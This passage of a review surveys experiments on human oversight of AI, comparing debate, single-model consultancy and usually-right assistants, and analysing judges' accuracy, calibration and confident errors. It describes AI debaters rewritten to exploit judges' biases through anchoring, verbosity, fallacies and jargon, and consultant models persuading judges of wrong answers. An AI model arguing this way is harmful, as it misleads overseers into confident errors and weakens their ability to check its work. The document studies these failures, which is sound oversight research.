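| Brier score if every judge had stated the group's accuracy | 0.233 | 0.210 | 0.237 | 0.240 |

Before the sessions, both sets of judges did slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50 percent. After a debate they did slightly better, and after a consultancy they did much worse. A group that was right 60 percent of the time would have to claim 91 percent confidence on every verdict to score 0.335.

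The last row of the table shows how much of each change came from accuracy alone. Under consultancy, lower accuracy accounts for only 0.003 of the 0.069 rise in the score, so almost all of the damage was in the judges' confidence. Under debate, higher accuracy accounts for 0.023 of the 0.041 improvement, and the rest came from confidence ratings that fitted the verdicts better. This is stronger evidence than Khan and colleagues had, because their lower Brier scores in debate could have come entirely from higher accuracy. But even after a debate, the judges would have scored better if they had reported 70 percent confidence every time.

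These scores treat the ratings as probabilities, which is doubtful at the bottom of the scale. Some judges rated their confidence in a true-or-false answer at 40 or below, yet the published percentages imply that their first answers were right roughly half the time. Such low ratings make the Brier score worse, so the score improves when these judges move up towards the middle of the scale for any reason. This may explain some of the improvement after debate, but it cannot explain the deterioration after consultancy, where the same effect would have improved the score.

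The consultant was about as persuasive when it was wrong as when it was right. The share of judges who agreed with it rose from 62 to 84 percent when it argued for the correct answer, and from 39 to 63 percent when it argued for the wrong one. Because the researchers assigned the two kinds of session about equally often, the gains and losses in accuracy nearly cancelled out.

The selection of judges weakens the comparison between debate and consultancy. All 68 judges did the consultancies first. Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and possibly better at weighing arguments. They don't seem to have known more about COVID-19, since their first answers were only slightly more accurate than those in the consultancies. The selection could have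 exaggerated debate's advantage, but it cannot explain why consultancy judges ended up worse than they began.

### Judges who stayed wrong

The study also reports how confidence changed among judges who gave the same wrong answer before and after a session. In the mainstream group, their confidence rose by 20.0 points under consultancy and 9.9 under debate, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.05). This comes close to measuring the harm directly, because the rise among these judges cannot come from an assistant correcting the hesitant errors and leaving only the confident ones.

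The published counts suggest that consultancy did more harm because judges often heard their wrong beliefs supported and never challenged. Mainstream judges stayed wrong in 48 consultancies, and in 39 of those the consultant spent three rounds arguing for the wrong answer the judge already believed. In the 47 debates where mainstream judges stayed wrong, they heard both sides, and their confidence rose less than in consultancy, but still by about ten points.

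However, this measure leaves out everyone who changed their answer. Mainstream judges ended up wrong in 100 of 227 consultancies and 67 of 232 debates. They had abandoned a correct answer in 52 of those consultancies and 20 of those debates, so the 20-point figure covers fewer than half of their final errors under consultancy. An overseer would also want to know whether people who have just been talked out of a correct answer are hesitant or completely convinced.

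The sceptics' accuracy, by contrast, rose under both protocols, from 59.3 to 64.3 percent in consultancy and from 62.0 to 69.0 percent in debate. The difference in final accuracy between the protocols was not statistically significant. Debate affected the sceptics' confidence most clearly when they were correct. Those who were right both times became 16.7 points more confident after a debate and 10.4 points more confident after a consultancy.

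### Truth-aligned confidence shift

Rahman and colleagues summarise these movements with the truth-aligned confidence shift, the change in mean signed confidence from before the session to after it. A judge whose confidence rises from 60 to 80 contributes +20 if they were right throughout and −20 if they were wrong throughout. A judge who switches from wrong at 60 to right at 60 contributes +120.

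| Truth-aligned confidence shift | Mainstream judges | Sceptical judges |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | +15.3 | +14.6 |
| Consultancy | −12.6 | +6.9 |

Both debate results are clearly above zero. The negative consultancy result is borderline significant (p = 0.05), and the positive one could easily be due to chance.

The measure is the change in a linear score. Linear scores are improper because extra confidence improves them whenever most verdicts are right, and the change in score has the same flaw. Suppose mainstream judges had given every verdict a confidence of 60 both before and after the debate, while their accuracy rose from 64.2 to 71.1 percent, as it did in the experiment. The shift would be +8.3. If the debate had also raised their confidence to 75 on every verdict, right or wrong, the shift would be +14.6, almost the same as the published +15.3.

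The published figure is therefore consistent with debate helping some judges find the right answer while making all of them more confident, whether or not they were right, though it doesn't show that this happened. The 47 debates in which mainstream judges became more confident in a wrong answer lowered the average by only 2 points.

A negative shift is easier to interpret. Mainstream judges were still right more often than not after a consultancy, so a uniform rise in confidence would have raised the measure slightly. It fell because judges switched to wrong answers or grew more confident in them. Truth-aligned confidence rose in about 60 percent of debates and just under half of consultancies, and a few large reversals have little effect on these shares.

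### Unfamiliar science and technology

Carro and colleagues chose topics on which most people have only weak opinions, such as mirror-image molecules, exascale computers and supersonic airliners. Participants first picked one of two general statements, for example that people have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers call those who picked the true statement "grounded" and those who picked the false one "erroneous". Everyone then chose between two more specific statements and rated their confidence. Some read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, while others questioned a single copy that argued for an assigned statement. They then answered and rated their confidence again. The study also had three other conditions and analysed 507 human judgments in total. Each person judged only one session.

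Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent (p = 0.028), while accuracy under consultancy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. The appendix gives each group's average confidence.

| Before → after | People | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, grounded | 47 | 62% → 70% | 55 → 66 | −6 → −4 |
| Debate, erroneous | 45 | 20% → 44% | 61 → 70 | 41 → 25 |
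| Debate, all | 92 | 41% → 58% | 58 → 68 | 17 → 10 |
| Consultancy, grounded | 48 | 60% → 58% | 58 → 73 | −3 → 14 |
| Consultancy, erroneous | 32 | 38% → 34% | 57 → 74 | 19 → 40 |
| Consultancy, all | 80 | 51% → 49% | 57 → 73 | 6 → 25 |

Confidence rose in every group. After debates, accuracy rose more than confidence among the mistaken judges, so their overconfidence shrank. After consultancies, confidence rose by about 16 points but accuracy did not improve. The confidence ratings are not strictly probabilities, so a gap of 25 between confidence and accuracy is not exactly 25 percentage points of overconfidence. But everyone used the same scale twice, so it is still meaningful that the gap grew after consultancies and shrank after debates.

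The consultancy judges who were wrong are the most worrying group. The 32 judges in consultancy finished with an average confidence of 74, although only 11 were right. That average includes the correct judges, but even if all 11 of them had said 100, the other 21 would have averaged 61.

The case for debate rests on how individuals changed their answers rather than on their final accuracy. In debate, 19 people moved from a wrong answer to the right one and 4 moved the other way. Under consultancy, nearly as many people moved in one direction as in the other. But the final accuracies differ by only 9 points, with a standard error of nearly 8, and the debate group's accuracy of 58 percent among 92 people is not reliably better than guessing. The debate group also happened to start 10 points lower, which left it more room to improve.

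Taking part in a conversation may also have made people in consultancy more confident, since they asked questions while people in debate only read. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the COVID-19 judges asked questions under both protocols and consultancy still harmed their calibration more than debate did.

In one of the other conditions, 89 people read a debate and then answered a related question that the debaters had not discussed. Their average confidence was 53 on the original question and 57 on the new one, but the difference was not statistically significant. They answered the new question correctly 58 percent of the time, which nearly matched their confidence. Judges may grow more confident mainly about the specific point debated.

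### Does high confidence mark the right verdicts?

Carro and colleagues describe confidence after debate as a meaningful signal of correctness. Their evidence is that accuracy rose from 61.3 percent across all verdicts to 75.0 percent among the 27.6 percent that met a confidence threshold of 85. About 7 in every 100 verdicts in the full pool met the threshold but were wrong. The pool combined verdicts from the basic debate condition with verdicts from a condition in which people discussed the debate afterwards.

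The figures support the researchers' reading if the question is whether confident verdicts are more accurate than hesitant ones. Verdicts below 85 confidence must have been right about 56 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for those at 85 or above. Judges gave 34 percent of their correct verdicts at 85 or above, but only 18 percent of their wrong ones. Of about 220 verdicts, only about 60 were in the confident group, and about 15 of those were wrong. With so few verdicts, the group's true accuracy could be around 11 points higher or lower.

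In this experiment, confidence was a reasonable way to decide which verdicts to review first, but a poor reason to leave any unreviewed. If one confident verdict in four is wrong, accepting such verdicts unchecked makes sense for an organisation only if missing one error is less bad than doing four reviews. A stricter confidence threshold would hardly help, since raising it from 75 to 85 improved accuracy by only one point.

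The voting results also give no sign that debate made confidence more informative. Weighting votes by confidence beat a simple majority by only two of the 72 groups, both before and after the debate.

Discussion after the debate made judges more confident without making them more accurate. In groups of people, average confidence rose from 66 to 71 while accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent. In another condition, one person talked to two language models that argued for opposite answers. Average confidence rose from 71 to 76 and accuracy from 54 to 57 percent, but the change in accuracy was well within the range of chance. These people had heard both sides twice, yet their average confidence was 19 points above their accuracy, so hearing an opposing argument evidently does not guarantee that people become suitably cautious.

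### Arguments built to exploit bias

The debaters in these two studies tried to be persuasive, but the researchers did not build particular tricks into their arguments. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) deliberately built such tricks into the debates in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. Their 369 judges each read one debate about a detective story they had not seen. One AI accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect, and both could use only facts from the story. Judges earned an extra 50 cents for picking the culprit. After giving their verdict, they rated their confidence on a seven-point scale.

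In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to exploit a known bias. They used four methods:

- anchoring, in which the debater kept returning to the facts it had presented at the start
- verbosity, in which it made the same case at greater length
- fallacies, such as false dilemmas and hasty generalisations
- jargon, in which it used technical or legal language to sound more authoritative

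The rewritten side accused the culprit in half of these debates and the innocent suspect in the other half, so the researchers could separate the effect of style from that of truth. On average, the manipulation shifted verdicts towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points (p = 0.002). The estimates for the four methods ranged from 7 to 11 points, but the study was too small to confirm any one of them.

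The 8.6 points are half the difference between how often judges chose the first speaker's suspect when that side was manipulated (67 percent) and when the other side was (50 percent). In the unmanipulated debates, judges chose the first speaker's suspect 71 percent of the time. Compared with that baseline, manipulation helped the second speaker a great deal but did not help the first. This asymmetry may not be real, since the baseline comes from only 72 judges and four debates, but because of it, 8.6 points is only a rough guide to the effect of manipulation in any particular debate.

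### Confident judges who were mostly wrong

The study's main hypothesis was about which side judges chose. The researchers examined confidence in a secondary analysis, alongside several other possible influences.

Of the 369 judges, 107 reported a confidence of 6 or 7, the top two levels, and fewer than half of those 107 were right. They made at least 54 confident errors, or about 15 per hundred verdicts. Accuracy across all judges was about 52 percent, so the confident ones did no better than the rest. They gave 29 percent of all verdicts and at least 30 percent of the wrong ones, so a reviewer who used confidence to decide which verdicts to check would have done no better than by choosing at random.

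Confidence was instead related to the manipulation. Among the 297 judges of manipulated debates, the odds of choosing the manipulated side rose by 19 percent with each point of confidence (p = 0.048). At that rate, if half of the judges with a confidence of 3 chose the manipulated side, two-thirds of those with a confidence of 7 would. This evidence is weak, because the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.00 (no relationship) to 1.42, and the result would probably not survive a correction for the number of secondary tests. Because judges rated their confidence only once, the study can't show whether the manipulation made them more confident or whether people who felt confident for other reasons were easier to sway.

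The manipulated side was telling the truth in half of the debates, so judges who chose it were not necessarily wrong. The 88 judges who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for everyone else. They were about as accurate as the others (52 against 51 percent), since discounting the manipulated side makes a judge more likely to reject it when it is telling the truth as well as when it is not.

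Liu and colleagues tested each manipulated debate on six language models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. Otherwise they regenerated it. The 8.6-point shift therefore comes from arguments that had already swayed at least one model, and ordinary wordiness or jargon might have less effect. The wordy arguments also included an extra supporting reason, so some judges may have been responding sensibly to a stronger case.

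The choice of stories may matter even more for the findings on confidence. The four stories varied greatly in difficulty. Among the 242 judges whose written explanations the researchers analysed, accuracy ranged from 72 percent on one story to 29 percent on another. In a story about a stolen necklace, the culprit's pointed heels had left marks in the carpet, but an innocent colonel wore a suit with large pockets. Of the 34 judges who relied on physical evidence, 29 were right, compared with only 2 of the 13 who relied on who had the opportunity. Many of those 13 had focused on the pockets.

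A judge who focuses on the pockets has a clear reason for the verdict and may feel as sure as one who noticed the heel marks. If a story leads most people to the wrong suspect, the most confident readers may well be the most likely to be wrong. Confidence could predict correct verdicts on the easy stories and wrong ones on the misleading stories, and the two effects would cancel in the overall figures. Four stories are too few to show how often real questions mislead people in this way.

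### When did confidence track the truth?

An experimenter who measured only accuracy could easily have missed the harm done by consultancy, in which judges hear from a single adviser. Accuracy fell by only 1.4 percentage points in the COVID-19 study and 2.5 in the study of unfamiliar technologies. In the first study, the harm showed in the Brier score, which rose far above 0.25. In the second, it showed in the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which grew from 6 points to 25.

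A rise in confidence is not enough to identify the harm, because average confidence also rose after debates. Debate differed in that accuracy rose too. The truth-aligned confidence shift combines the changes in confidence and accuracy into a single number, and in the COVID-19 study it ranked the protocols in the same order as the Brier score. But it cannot show whether confidence grew more on right answers than on wrong ones.

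Carro and colleagues and Liu and colleagues reached opposite results on whether the most confident judges are more often right. Selective accuracy suits this comparison because it depends only on the order of the ratings, so it works for both a 100-point and a seven-point scale. The confident judges' selective accuracy was 75 percent in one study and below 50 percent in the other. With about 60 and 107 people in these groups, chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

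The kind of question may explain the difference. In the technology debates, one side could name a fact that settled the matter. In one, the truthful debater pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976, and a reader who recognised this had good grounds to be sure. In the detective debates, both sides used the same facts but disagreed about what they implied, so a confident judge had often just found one interpretation more natural. The manipulated style could have further weakened the link between confidence and truth, but a comparison with the unmanipulated debates would rest on only 21 highly confident judges.

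None of these results shows whether debate leaves people with more confident errors than they had before. In the COVID-19 study, the number of wrong answers among mainstream judges fell from 83 before the debates to 67 after them. In 47 of those 67 cases, the judge had been wrong from the start and had become about 10 points more confident. The number of errors held with at least 90 percent confidence could therefore have risen if many of these judges began at 85 percent, whereas few would have crossed that threshold if most began at 60. Both studies that asked for confidence twice collected the ratings needed to check this by counting the wrong answers above a fixed threshold before and after each session.

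## Experiments with one assistant that is usually right

People who use an AI model at work usually get one answer, from a model they know is right more often than not. Agreeing with every answer is then a sensible policy, unlike in ordinary consultancy, and it can make judges much more accurate than they would be alone.

Suppose the assistant is right on 75 of 100 questions and the judge accepts every answer. The judge is then wrong on the same 25 questions as the assistant. A judge who accepts every answer with 75 percent confidence is calibrated and makes no confident errors at a 90 percent threshold, while one who accepts them with 95 percent confidence makes 25. Both judges have the same accuracy, so the experimenter has to look at their confidence on the questions the assistant got wrong.

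### Chatting with a model

Bowman and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2022, with a model far weaker than today's. One group of five people answered questions from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, many on specialised subjects. Another five answered questions from QuALITY, a reading test about long stories, with five minutes per question. Everyone answered 100 questions while chatting with the model and then a different 100 alone. When the researchers asked the model directly for the answers, it got 57 percent of the exam questions and 59 percent of the story questions right.

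The judges were supposed to reach answers in which they could justifiably be confident, so calibration matters here as much as accuracy.

| | Exam questions, alone | Exam questions, with model | Timed stories, alone | Timed stories, with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 57% | 75% | 49% | 77% |
| Mean confidence | 54% | 80% | 38% | 75% |
| Confidence minus accuracy | −3 | +5 | −11 | −2 |
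| Calibration error | 6 | 12 | 17 | 7 |

The model made judges much more accurate and much more confident on both tasks. On the stories, judges working alone had been underconfident by 11 points, and the extra confidence mostly corrected this. On the exam questions, they had been close to calibrated alone and became slightly overconfident with the model.

The calibration error in the last row is an unweighted average over the five confidence levels, unlike ECE, so a level that judges chose ten times counts as much as one they chose 200 times. Assisted judges averaged 75 to 80 percent confidence, so they can't have used the lowest levels often, which makes their calibration error noisy. The signed gap in the row above weights every verdict equally and is easier to trust, although it can hide errors that cancel out.

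These results come from only four people per task. In each group, one person scored so well without the model (84 and 89 percent) that Bowman and colleagues excluded their results, because the experiment needs judges who lack knowledge that the model has. They acknowledge that these exclusions make it harder to see cases where assistance doesn't help.

The clearest sign of confident error comes from the combined answers. The researchers multiplied the four judges' probabilities for each answer and chose the answer with the highest product. On the exam questions, this gave the maximum confidence of 99 percent on 84 of 100 questions, but only 81 percent of those answers were right. About 16 of the 22 mistakes on the exam were therefore made at maximum confidence, as were about 11 of the 14 mistakes on the stories. Multiplying probabilities makes sense if each judge contributes independent evidence,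 but these four had all consulted the same model. A single false claim from it could mislead several of them at once, and multiplying their probabilities would then increase confidence in the wrong answer.

Individual judges also made confident mistakes. Bowman and colleagues report that judges sometimes accepted plausible false claims because they knew too little about the subject to check them. Their paper doesn't report how often this happened, or how confident judges were on the questions the model got wrong.

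### Oversight or deference?

Judges were much more accurate with the model's help than without it, and much more accurate than the model itself. Bowman and colleagues report that the judges first asked for specific facts, restarted the conversation to see whether the model would repeat a claim, and tested each answer as a separate true-or-false question. If these techniques produced the gain, the judges were catching the model's mistakes.

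Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts and found that, on the exam questions, judges who ended up right had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, and those who ended up wrong had sent 5.6. In a second data set, which Bowman and colleagues had collected with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Judges who restarted the conversation were also less likely to be right. There was no such pattern on the story questions. Recchia and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation: on the exam questions, people may have answered by themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't.

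A rough calculation shows that this strategy could account for the whole gain. Suppose judges know the answers to a share k of the exam questions and guess among the four options on the rest. Their unassisted accuracy of 57 percent gives

k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.57,

so k is about 0.43. If they accept the model's answer on the other 57 percent of questions, and it is right on 57 percent of those, their accuracy is 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57, or just over 75 percent. The real figure was 75.4. For the stories, the same calculation gives 72 percent, five points below the real figure. That fits the researchers' view that the strategy was little use there, since nobody had time to read the whole story.

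The match doesn't prove that people behaved this way. The calculation assumes that the model does equally well on questions the judge can and can't answer, which is probably too generous. The transcripts are also hard to interpret, because difficult questions would lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes even if the questioning helped. But the accuracy gain alone can't establish that anyone was supervising the model. A judge who defers whenever they don't know the answer never catches a mistake on those questions, and as models answer more questions correctly, the judge's own knowledge adds less.

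### Talking to a model that is right three times out of four

Recchia and colleagues then designed an experiment in which this strategy would not work well. They recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four questions with two possible answers, on subjects most of them knew little about. GPT-3.5 had already answered every question, and got exactly three of each person's four right. The judges knew only that the model was usually right. They stated a probability for each answer, talked to the model for as long as they liked, and stated the probabilities again. Half of them also read an argument by the model for each answer before the conversation.

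Judges' accuracy rose from 55 to 71 percent, which was significantly below the 75 percent they would have scored by accepting the model's original answers. Judges who read the two arguments were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for those who didn't. A £6 bonus for questioning the model in a way that an AI could successfully imitate made no detectable difference.

In the published counts, judges gave 72 correct verdicts on the 192 occasions when the model's original answer was wrong, an accuracy of 38 percent. To reach 71 percent overall, they must have been right about 82 percent of the time when the model was right. If their first guesses were about equally accurate on both kinds of question, the conversation raised their accuracy by 27 points where the model was right and lowered it by 17 points where it was wrong.

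The researchers measured the shift towards the model's answer in log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the judge's confidence in that answer. The average rise was 1.51 when the model was right and 0.80 when it was wrong. For a judge who started at 50 percent, those rises would mean 82 percent confidence in a right answer and 69 percent in a wrong one. Judges could partly tell right answers from wrong ones, but on average they still moved towards the wrong ones.

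The real effect of wrong advice was probably larger than 0.80. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which judges overcame a wrong original answer, and found that the model had supported the correct answer during 20 of them. Those 20 judges had followed good advice, but the analysis counts them as having resisted bad advice. If they moved away from the model's original answer by 1.5, the average rise in the remaining 172 conversations was nearer 1.1. In 40 of the 72, judges caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the right answer together from several replies. The other 12 included four people who seem to have recorded the opposite of what they meant.

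### When the Brier score rewards deference

Reading arguments for both answers made judges more cautious. Their average shift towards the model's answer was 1.07, compared with 1.60 for judges who read no arguments. They were also significantly more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

The group without the arguments nevertheless had the better Brier score, at 0.329 against 0.376 (p = 0.006). These figures must be on Brier's original scale, where a judge who always says 50 percent scores 0.5. On the single-answer scale, a group that was right 69 percent of the time and claimed complete certainty on every verdict would score only 0.31, which is lower than both published figures. Halving the published figures converts them to the single-answer scale, giving about 0.165 and 0.188.

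Recchia and colleagues attribute the result to deference. The judges who saw no arguments trusted the model more, and the model was right on three-quarters of the questions. Their small gains on each of those questions outweighed their losses on the rest. The researchers warn that the result may not hold with a less reliable model. An experimenter who chose between the two protocols by Brier score would pick the one that did worse on the questions the model got wrong.

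With an assistant that is right 75 percent of the time, a judge who accepts every answer at 75 percent confidence scores 0.1875 on the single-answer scale, almost exactly the same as the judges who read the arguments. This score is fair for anyone who will use the verdicts on a similar mix of questions, but it is a poor measure of oversight.

### Twenty minutes of online research

For their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom as judges, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, judges stated a probability before and after reading an answer and explanation by GPT-4. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI tools, and gave a final probability. GPT-4's answers were right 75 percent of the time, and the instructions described them as "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".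 Half of the judges also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer.

The lists did not improve final accuracy, which was 73 percent with them and 74 percent without. Neither group beat the 75 percent they would have scored by accepting all of the model's answers. Ten other people who researched the questions without seeing any AI answer were right 73 percent of the time.

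Individual scores varied more among the unassisted people than among the assisted judges who didn't receive the lists. The ten unassisted people ranged from 50 to 90 percent, and two of them outscored all 106 assisted judges. The assisted judges without the lists had a standard deviation of only 4 points. If each of them had a 74 percent chance of being right on every question, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6 points. Scores can cluster this tightly when most people get the same questions right and the same ones wrong. That would happen if they were following the same AI, but also if some questions were easy for everyone and others misled everyone.

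### How much confidence rose on right and wrong answers

After doing their research, judges were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues show this in graphs, and readers can estimate the size of each increase from the published averages and regression results.

For judges without the lists, the log odds on the correct answer rose by an average of 1.17 between the first and final ratings. Let R be the rise towards the model's answer when it was right and W the rise when it was wrong. Moving towards a wrong answer means moving away from the correct one, so

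0.75R − 0.25W = 1.17.

The regression puts R − W at 0.72. Solving the two equations gives R ≈ 2.0 and W ≈ 1.3.

These rises cover both reading the answer and researching it. In a further regression, the research stage accounts for about 0.77 of the 1.17, which leaves 0.40 for reading. If judges could not tell right answers from wrong ones just by reading them, reading would have raised confidence by about 0.8 in both cases. The table converts these estimates into probabilities for a judge who starts at 50 percent.

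| Probability given to the model's answer | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading it | 50% | 50% |
| After reading it | 69% | 69% |
| After online research | 88% | 78% |

Research therefore raised confidence by about 19 points in right answers and 9 in wrong ones. If reading had already moved people further towards right answers than wrong ones, research would account for more of the rise in confidence in wrong answers. The estimates are rough, because W alone has a standard error of at least 0.2.

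Accuracy could not have shown this change, because a judge who followed the table would choose the model's answer every time and be right on 75 percent of questions both before and after the research. The overall Brier score would improve from 0.191 to 0.163 and the log score from −0.82 to −0.68, but on the questions the model got wrong, the Brier score would worsen from 0.48 to 0.61. A count of confident errors would show the harm only if the threshold for calling an answer confident fell between 69 and 78 percent.

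### Was it confirmation bias?

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence on wrong answers to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. An AI's explanation of a legal question may contain five true statements and one false one. A judge who looks up the true statements finds support for each and may become more confident in the conclusion, even though the conclusion depends on the false one. The effect persisted among the 39 judges in a second round of recruitment, who earned an extra $15 for each right answer.

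Another possible explanation, which the experiment doesn't rule out, is that the model was wrong mainly on questions where online sources are misleading or hard to interpret. In that case, people who never saw its answer would also have grown more confident in the wrong option. The ten unassisted people did the same research on their own, so comparing their confidence on those questions with the assisted judges' would help separate the two explanations. But ten people is a small group, and the published comparison covers only accuracy.

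In a revised version of the paper, published in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in March 2026, Recchia and colleagues move the reanalysis of the 2022 transcripts into the main text and reduce the experiment with 192 people to a short preliminary study. Their summary of that experiment gives accuracy but leaves out the Brier scores. It also names GPT-3.5 as the model, whereas the earlier version twice names GPT-4 when it introduces the experiment. The new abstract still reports that judges became more confident in wrong answers. It adds that little can be concluded about scalable oversight more broadly from the failure of the two kinds of help, because both were simple.

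### Dividing the work by the AI's confidence

An organisation can also use most of the assistant's answers without human review and ask people only about the doubtful ones. *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, tested this with 1,918 sentences from a chatbot's replies, which judges had to mark as accurate or inaccurate. The researchers trained an AI fact-checker that broke a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they implied and gave a label. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common label. The AI's confidence was the share of the remaining outputs that gave this label.

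The AI was right on 87.7 percent of sentences, compared with 75.1 percent for an individual judge. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62 percent or lower, it was right on only 60.5 percent, while a majority vote of human judges was right on 71.3 percent. Using the human vote for those 280 sentences and the AI's label for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent. The researchers chose the 62 percent threshold using the same sentences, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on new ones.

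The rule relies on the AI's confidence, as an organisation might rely on a human judge's, and it has the same weakness, which is that no person checks the confident mistakes. The published percentages imply that the AI made about 236 mistakes, about 125 of them above the threshold. In a later round, the researchers showed judges some of the AI's evidence, and overall accuracy rose to 91.3 percent. Mistakes above the threshold then made up about three-quarters of those remaining.

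### Labels, evidence and over-reliance

The researchers ran ten experiments, with separate groups of about 72 judges each, to find out what kind of help people should get on the doubtful sentences. One group worked without assistance, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output. The table gives the average accuracy of individual judges on the 280 sentences. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the published regression results and overall averages.

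| Shown to the judge | AI right | AI wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71% | 62% | 67% |
| Search results | about 71% | about 65% | 69% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79% | 64% | 73% |
| Label and confidence score | about 78% | about 53% | about 68% |
| Quotations, reasoning and labels | 86% | about 45% | 70% |
| Quotations, reasoning, labels and confidence score | 84% | about 46% | about 69% |
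| Two full outputs arguing for opposite labels | about 69% | about 59% | 65% |

Judges who saw reasoning and labels gained about 15 points when the AI was right and lost about 16 when it was wrong. The last column combines both cases, so most forms of help look harmless and slightly useful there. *Human-AI Complementarity* defines over-reliance as assisted judges doing worse than unassisted ones on the sentences that the AI got wrong. Only the combination of search results and quotations raised accuracy significantly when the AI was right without lowering it when the AI was wrong.

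A likely reason is that quotations can be useful even when the AI has misread them. A judge who sees only the quotation has to decide what it implies and may reach a different conclusion from the AI. If the judge also sees a label and a fluent explanation, checking whether the explanation sounds reasonable is easier than working out the answer independently.

The confidence score did little to prevent this. For these sentences it was never above 62 percent, so it was marked as low, and the judges had read that it was roughly the chance that the label was right. Yet on the AI's mistakes, judges who saw the score with the labels and reasoning did almost exactly as badly as those who saw only the labels and reasoning. Showing only the label had a smaller effect, which was not statistically significant.

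Paying judges for accuracy did not solve the problem either. In a follow-up, judges could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80 percent of their verdicts right. With this incentive, unassisted judges did better on the sentences the AI got wrong, but judges who saw the AI's reasoning and labels still did much worse on those sentences than unassisted judges.

The results also changed as the judges gained experience. In a third round, unassisted judges were right on 74.1 percent of the doubtful sentences. Quotations no longer helped significantly, and judges who saw everything, including the confidence score, were right only 70.0 percent of the time (p = 0.004). Help that is harmless for beginners can therefore lower the accuracy of people who have learned to do the task well.

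The judges rated their confidence in every verdict on a four-point scale from "not at all confident" to "completely confident", but the researchers did not use these ratings in their analysis. The results therefore don't show how confident the judges were when they were wrong.

### Splitting the change in confidence

When an assistant is usually right, the most informative measure is the change in the judge's confidence in the assistant's answer, averaged separately over the assistant's right and wrong answers. Calculating it requires the answer key and the probability the judge gives that answer before and after assistance. The measure works even when judges initially disagree with the assistant, because both probabilities are for the same answer.

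The two averages have a natural benchmark. If the assistant is right 75 percent of the time, learning its answer should raise a calibrated judge's log odds on that answer by ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1. Anything else the judge learns should, on average, push the figure above 1.1 when the assistant is right and below 1.1 when it is wrong, because genuine evidence tends to point away from false answers. (This assumes that the assistant is equally reliable whether or not the judge's first guess was right.)

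| Average rise in log odds on the assistant's answer | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated judge who accepts every answer | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Conversation with GPT-3.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4's answer and online research | about 2.0 | about 1.3 |

By this standard, the conversations helped people discount wrong answers, although part of the effect came from the model changing its answer. Online research raised people's confidence in right answers but did not bring their confidence in wrong ones clearly below the level that trust alone would justify. The estimate of 1.3 is too uncertain to show that their confidence in wrong answers was above that level.

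Like mean confidence when wrong, an average rise doesn't show how much judges differ. Recchia and colleagues capped probabilities at 99 percent, so a judge who goes from 50 percent to certainty adds 4.6 to the total. An average rise of 1.3 could mean that everyone moved to about 78 percent, or that 28 percent of judges became certain and the rest did not move. Only the second pattern would produce confident errors at a 90 percent threshold, and it would produce many. A study should therefore also report how many of the assistant's wrong answers judges accepted with confidence above a fixed threshold, before and after the assistance.

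A good assistant gives few wrong answers to study, which is the main practical difficulty. Each of the 192 people in the first experiment saw only one wrong answer, and the margin of error for the rise was about twice as wide on wrong answers as on right ones. With an assistant that is right 95 percent of the time, an experimenter would need 20 verdicts, on average, to observe one response to a mistake.

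## Studies of AI advice to lay people and doctors

In a typical study by psychologists or researchers in human-computer interaction, a person solves a puzzle, predicts a stranger's income or reads a brain scan, sees what an AI suggests, and gives a final answer. Many of these researchers also ask people how confident they are in their answers. They often write the AI's answers themselves, or pick questions they know it gets wrong, to get enough wrong answers to study.

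These studies are less direct evidence about oversight than the experiments with a single assistant. Participants use the AI as one source of evidence for getting a case right, and they aren't asked whether its work is good enough to accept. They can also see the puzzle or the scan, so they have their own grounds for disagreeing with the AI, unlike a judge who hasn't read the story. The AI usually gives one answer, perhaps with a short explanation, and doesn't defend it against questions. People who handle such advice well might still be persuaded by a model that argues at length for a wrong answer.

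### Guessing one's own score

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people in the United States answered 20 logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), with ChatGPT-4o in a window beside the questions. Participants had to send it at least one message per question, and they rated their confidence in each answer on a slider from "unsure" to "certain". They got about 13 questions right on average, three more than people who had answered the same questions without AI in an earlier study, but at the end they estimated that they had got about 17 right.

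An overestimate of 4 questions in 20 suggests 20 points of overconfidence, but it doesn't show how people spread their confidence over the individual answers. Someone who expected 17 right and got 13 might have been certain that 17 answers were right and the other three wrong, and been mistaken about four of the 17. Or they might have been 85 percent sure of each answer. At a 90 percent threshold, the first person made four confident errors and the second made none.

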